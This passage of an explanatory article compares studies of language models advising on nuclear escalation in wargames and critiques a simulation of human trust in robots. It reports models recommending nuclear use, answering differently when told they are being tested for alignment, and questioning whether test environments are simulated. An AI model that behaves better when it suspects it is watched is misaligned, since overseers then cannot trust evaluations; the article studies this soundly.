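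Although the models couldn't see these numbers, they could see how much territory they held, so they may have learned during a game that escalation helped them, though it is unclear to what extent. No people played the same game, so it is unknown whether the models were more willing to use nuclear weapons than people would have been under the same rules. The 95% figure applies to these models in this game and is not an estimate of the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

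### One model in three simulations

Payne has put the code online, but nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models. Two later experiments examined related questions using single decisions instead of whole games, and both included GPT-5.2.

Touchent wrote a board game in which only one side has nuclear weapons. Nine rounds have already been played, and an AI model, acting as a strategic adviser, chooses the last move. A launch always wins, and the enemy can't retaliate. Nine models each made the decision 30 times in each of three situations and four languages.

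Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Two experts in international relations wrote the scenarios. The models chose from fixed lists of options and answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

| Simulation | What the researcher counted | GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use |
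|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 17% |
| Payne, with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 100% |
| Touchent, in English | Decisions to launch | 100% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answers that recommended nuclear use in a crisis | Under 2% |

Part of the difference comes from measuring nuclear use per decision rather than per game. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of its decisions, and those decisions were independent, it would do so at least once in about 28% of games that long. But GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games overall, so the units can't explain the whole difference. The rest presumably comes from the rules, the scenarios and the options on offer. Someone's opinion of GPT-5.2 could therefore depend heavily on which of these simulations they had seen.

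Small changes in wording also matter within a single simulation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, which the model had presumably been doing anyway, its launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese about the same English text, it launched 37% of the time. The effect isn't universal, since five of the nine models launched in most cases whatever the language.

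Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects from wording. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike made DeepSeek choose nuclear threats or nuclear use 8.3 percentage points more often, and two other models about 4 points more often. The choice of country had a larger effect. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference need not be an error, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

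The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All five answers to an escalation question matched only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks a question only a few times can easily miss the nuclear answer and think she knows what the model will advise.

### When a model recognises the game

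People who know they are playing a game may not behave as they would in a crisis, a concern much older than language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites Emery's hypothesis that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames encourage escalation because they hide the ethical consequences of war. Researchers can test for such effects directly in language models by running the same model thousands of times and changing one sentence of the prompt.

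*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains that test results could be biased in either direction when a model recognises a simulation. The model may do things it wouldn't do in a real situation, which would make the test overstate the danger. But if it recognises that its values are being tested, it may behave better than usual, and the test would then understate the danger.

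There is evidence for both. Several of the models Touchent tested, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. For the models that refused, the game did not measure how they would respond to a direct question.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) found a shift in the opposite direction. Twenty current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

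That sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. It also changed which factor had the largest effect on the answers, from the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models to civilian deaths in 12. This shift happened mainly because success and domestic support counted for less, and the weight on civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. Chupilkin told the models about the test, so the experiment shows how they react to that information but not how often they would work it out for themselves.

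The Mythos 5 investigation offers some evidence on that second point. It followed a security incident in July 2026 that involved the UK's AI Security Institute and Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. The researchers placed several models in simulated computer environments and read their written reasoning. In a majority of runs, most of the models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. They often called the services real at one point and simulated at another. Every model except OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra called them real more often than simulated.

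These tests concerned computer security, and a model may recognise a simulation without mentioning it. Still, if models flag a realistic copy of GitHub as possibly fake, they are unlikely to mistake a war between State Alpha and State Beta for a real one.

### What comparisons can still tell

Researchers can reply that the results are useful even if a model recognizes that the scenario is a game. If that recognition shifts every answer by the same amount, the difference between two answers stays the same. A ministry could still learn which of two models escalates more, or whether a deadline makes one of them more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues take roughly this position, since they compare models with one another rather than with a correct answer.

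Chupilkin's results support part of this reply. All 20 models moved in the same direction, so the finding that an announced test lowers willingness to start a war looks robust. But the size of the drop ranged from 5 points to 27. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's willingness to start a war fell from 26.8, which was above average, to almost zero (0.06) when the extra sentence was added. Its rank among the models would therefore have been very different depending on whether it had recognised the test. The order of importance of success and civilian deaths also changed, so comparisons within one model aren't entirely reliable either.

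The safest comparison is between two versions of a game that are equally easy to recognise as games and differ in one respect, such as the same crisis with and without a deadline. Recognition might still weaken or strengthen the deadline's effect, so researchers should repeat the comparison with more and less realistic versions. If the effect has the same direction in all of them, it is more likely to hold outside the game.

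Comparisons like this can help a ministry choose between models or reject a badly worded prompt. But a model that escalates half as often as another could still escalate far too often, and a commander can't learn from these comparisons how often the advice will be bad in the situations she will face.

### Simulated soldiers

In these wargames, software takes the place of the leaders. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) also simulates the people who have to trust the machine. Simulated workers and robots share a space and carry out tasks, and each worker has a trust score from 0 to 100 that goes up or down according to rules Kalluri wrote. This is a constructive simulation, with no human participants.

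Kalluri ran five scenarios 50 times each, with five people and five robots. Each run represents about 33 hours of work. A scenario with unreliable robots had the lowest task success rate, 33.4%, and the highest trust, 73.2. Kalluri interprets this as dangerous overtrust that persists despite repeated failures.

The settings tell a different story, because the scenarios didn't start with the same level of trust.

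| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Trust at the end | Change | Tasks done successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 | 33.4% |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 | 50.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 | 50.9% |
| "Optimal" | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 | 57.0% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 | 63.8% |

The unreliable robots finished with the most trust because Kalluri gave them the most at the start. Trust in them rose the least of any group, and throughout the table the gains are larger for more reliable robots. The simulated people therefore responded to reliability in the right direction, but slowly. If the unreliable scenario had also started at 50 and trust had risen by the same 3 points, it would have ended at about 53, below the baseline. Overtrust, the gap between trust and the robots' reliability,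 would have been 13 points instead of 33. Kalluri's separate analysis, which varied one setting at a time, also found that more reliable robots earn more trust.

It is still odd that trust in a robot that fails more often than it succeeds should rise at all. The rules give a success a basic gain of 1.5 and a failure a basic loss of 2. If trust depended only on a robot's successes and failures, a robot with 40% reliability would produce losses twice as large as gains:

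(0.6 × 2) ÷ (0.4 × 1.5) = 2.

Another setting makes failures count for more, which should raise the ratio further, but in the runs it was 0.55. The simulated people must therefore have gained trust from something besides the robots' success. The likely source is the code that has robots send messages and repair trust, and Kalluri credits these repair mechanisms with keeping losses below gains. Real people may well respond to a robot's messages in this way, but the simulated people do so because they are programmed to.

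### What the validation covers

Kalluri describes the model as empirically validated. To check it, he varied eight factors, measured how strongly each correlated with trust, and compared the results with a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which combines many experiments on trust in robots. Four of the eight correlations fell within the meta-analysis's 95% confidence intervals, including the one for reliability, which was 0.59 in the model and 0.60 in the meta-analysis. The other four, for warmth, expertise, length of experience and the rate of collaboration, fell outside. The factors' order of importance was roughly the same in both, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

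Matching half of the targets is a modest success. However, Kalluri used the meta-analysis that supplied the targets to set some of the rules as well, including how fast trust grows and how much more a failure counts than a success. The match is therefore partly a check that the tuning worked.

In one case the tuning didn't work. Kalluri chose the rate at which trust falls so that total losses would be 1.3 to 1.7 times total gains, in line with the meta-analysis, but the ratio averaged 0.31 in the validation runs. He presents this gap as a discovery about when failures outweigh successes. It could equally mean that the simulated people recover their trust too easily, and only data from real people can show which explanation is right.

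The check also can't support the finding about overtrust, because correlations don't depend on the overall level of trust. If a programmer added 20 points to everyone's trust score, and nobody reached the top of the scale, every correlation would stay the same. The model would still pass the same four tests, but many more of its simulated people would trust their robots too much. To validate a claim about overtrust, Kalluri would have to compare the simulated trust scores with those of people who had worked with robots of known reliability.

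That comparison is missing from any simulation in which programmers write the rules for how people trust AI. As with the million clean runs, repeating the simulation adds no new information about real people. If an army used the results to design its training, and then tested the training on the same simulated soldiers, the training would appear to work even if it failed with real soldiers.

Such a model can still help researchers decide what to test. De Visser and colleagues had already seen real people's trust rise despite a robot's many mistakes, so the overtrust in Kalluri's simulation is plausible, though the simulation adds little evidence for it. An experiment could test his rules by giving one group of soldiers a glowing description of a robot that succeeds 40% of the time, giving another group a neutral one, and having the robot send status messages to half of each group. If the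 rules are right, the glowing description should still raise trust after many hours of failures, and the messages should raise it further. Kalluri also calls for trials with real teams.
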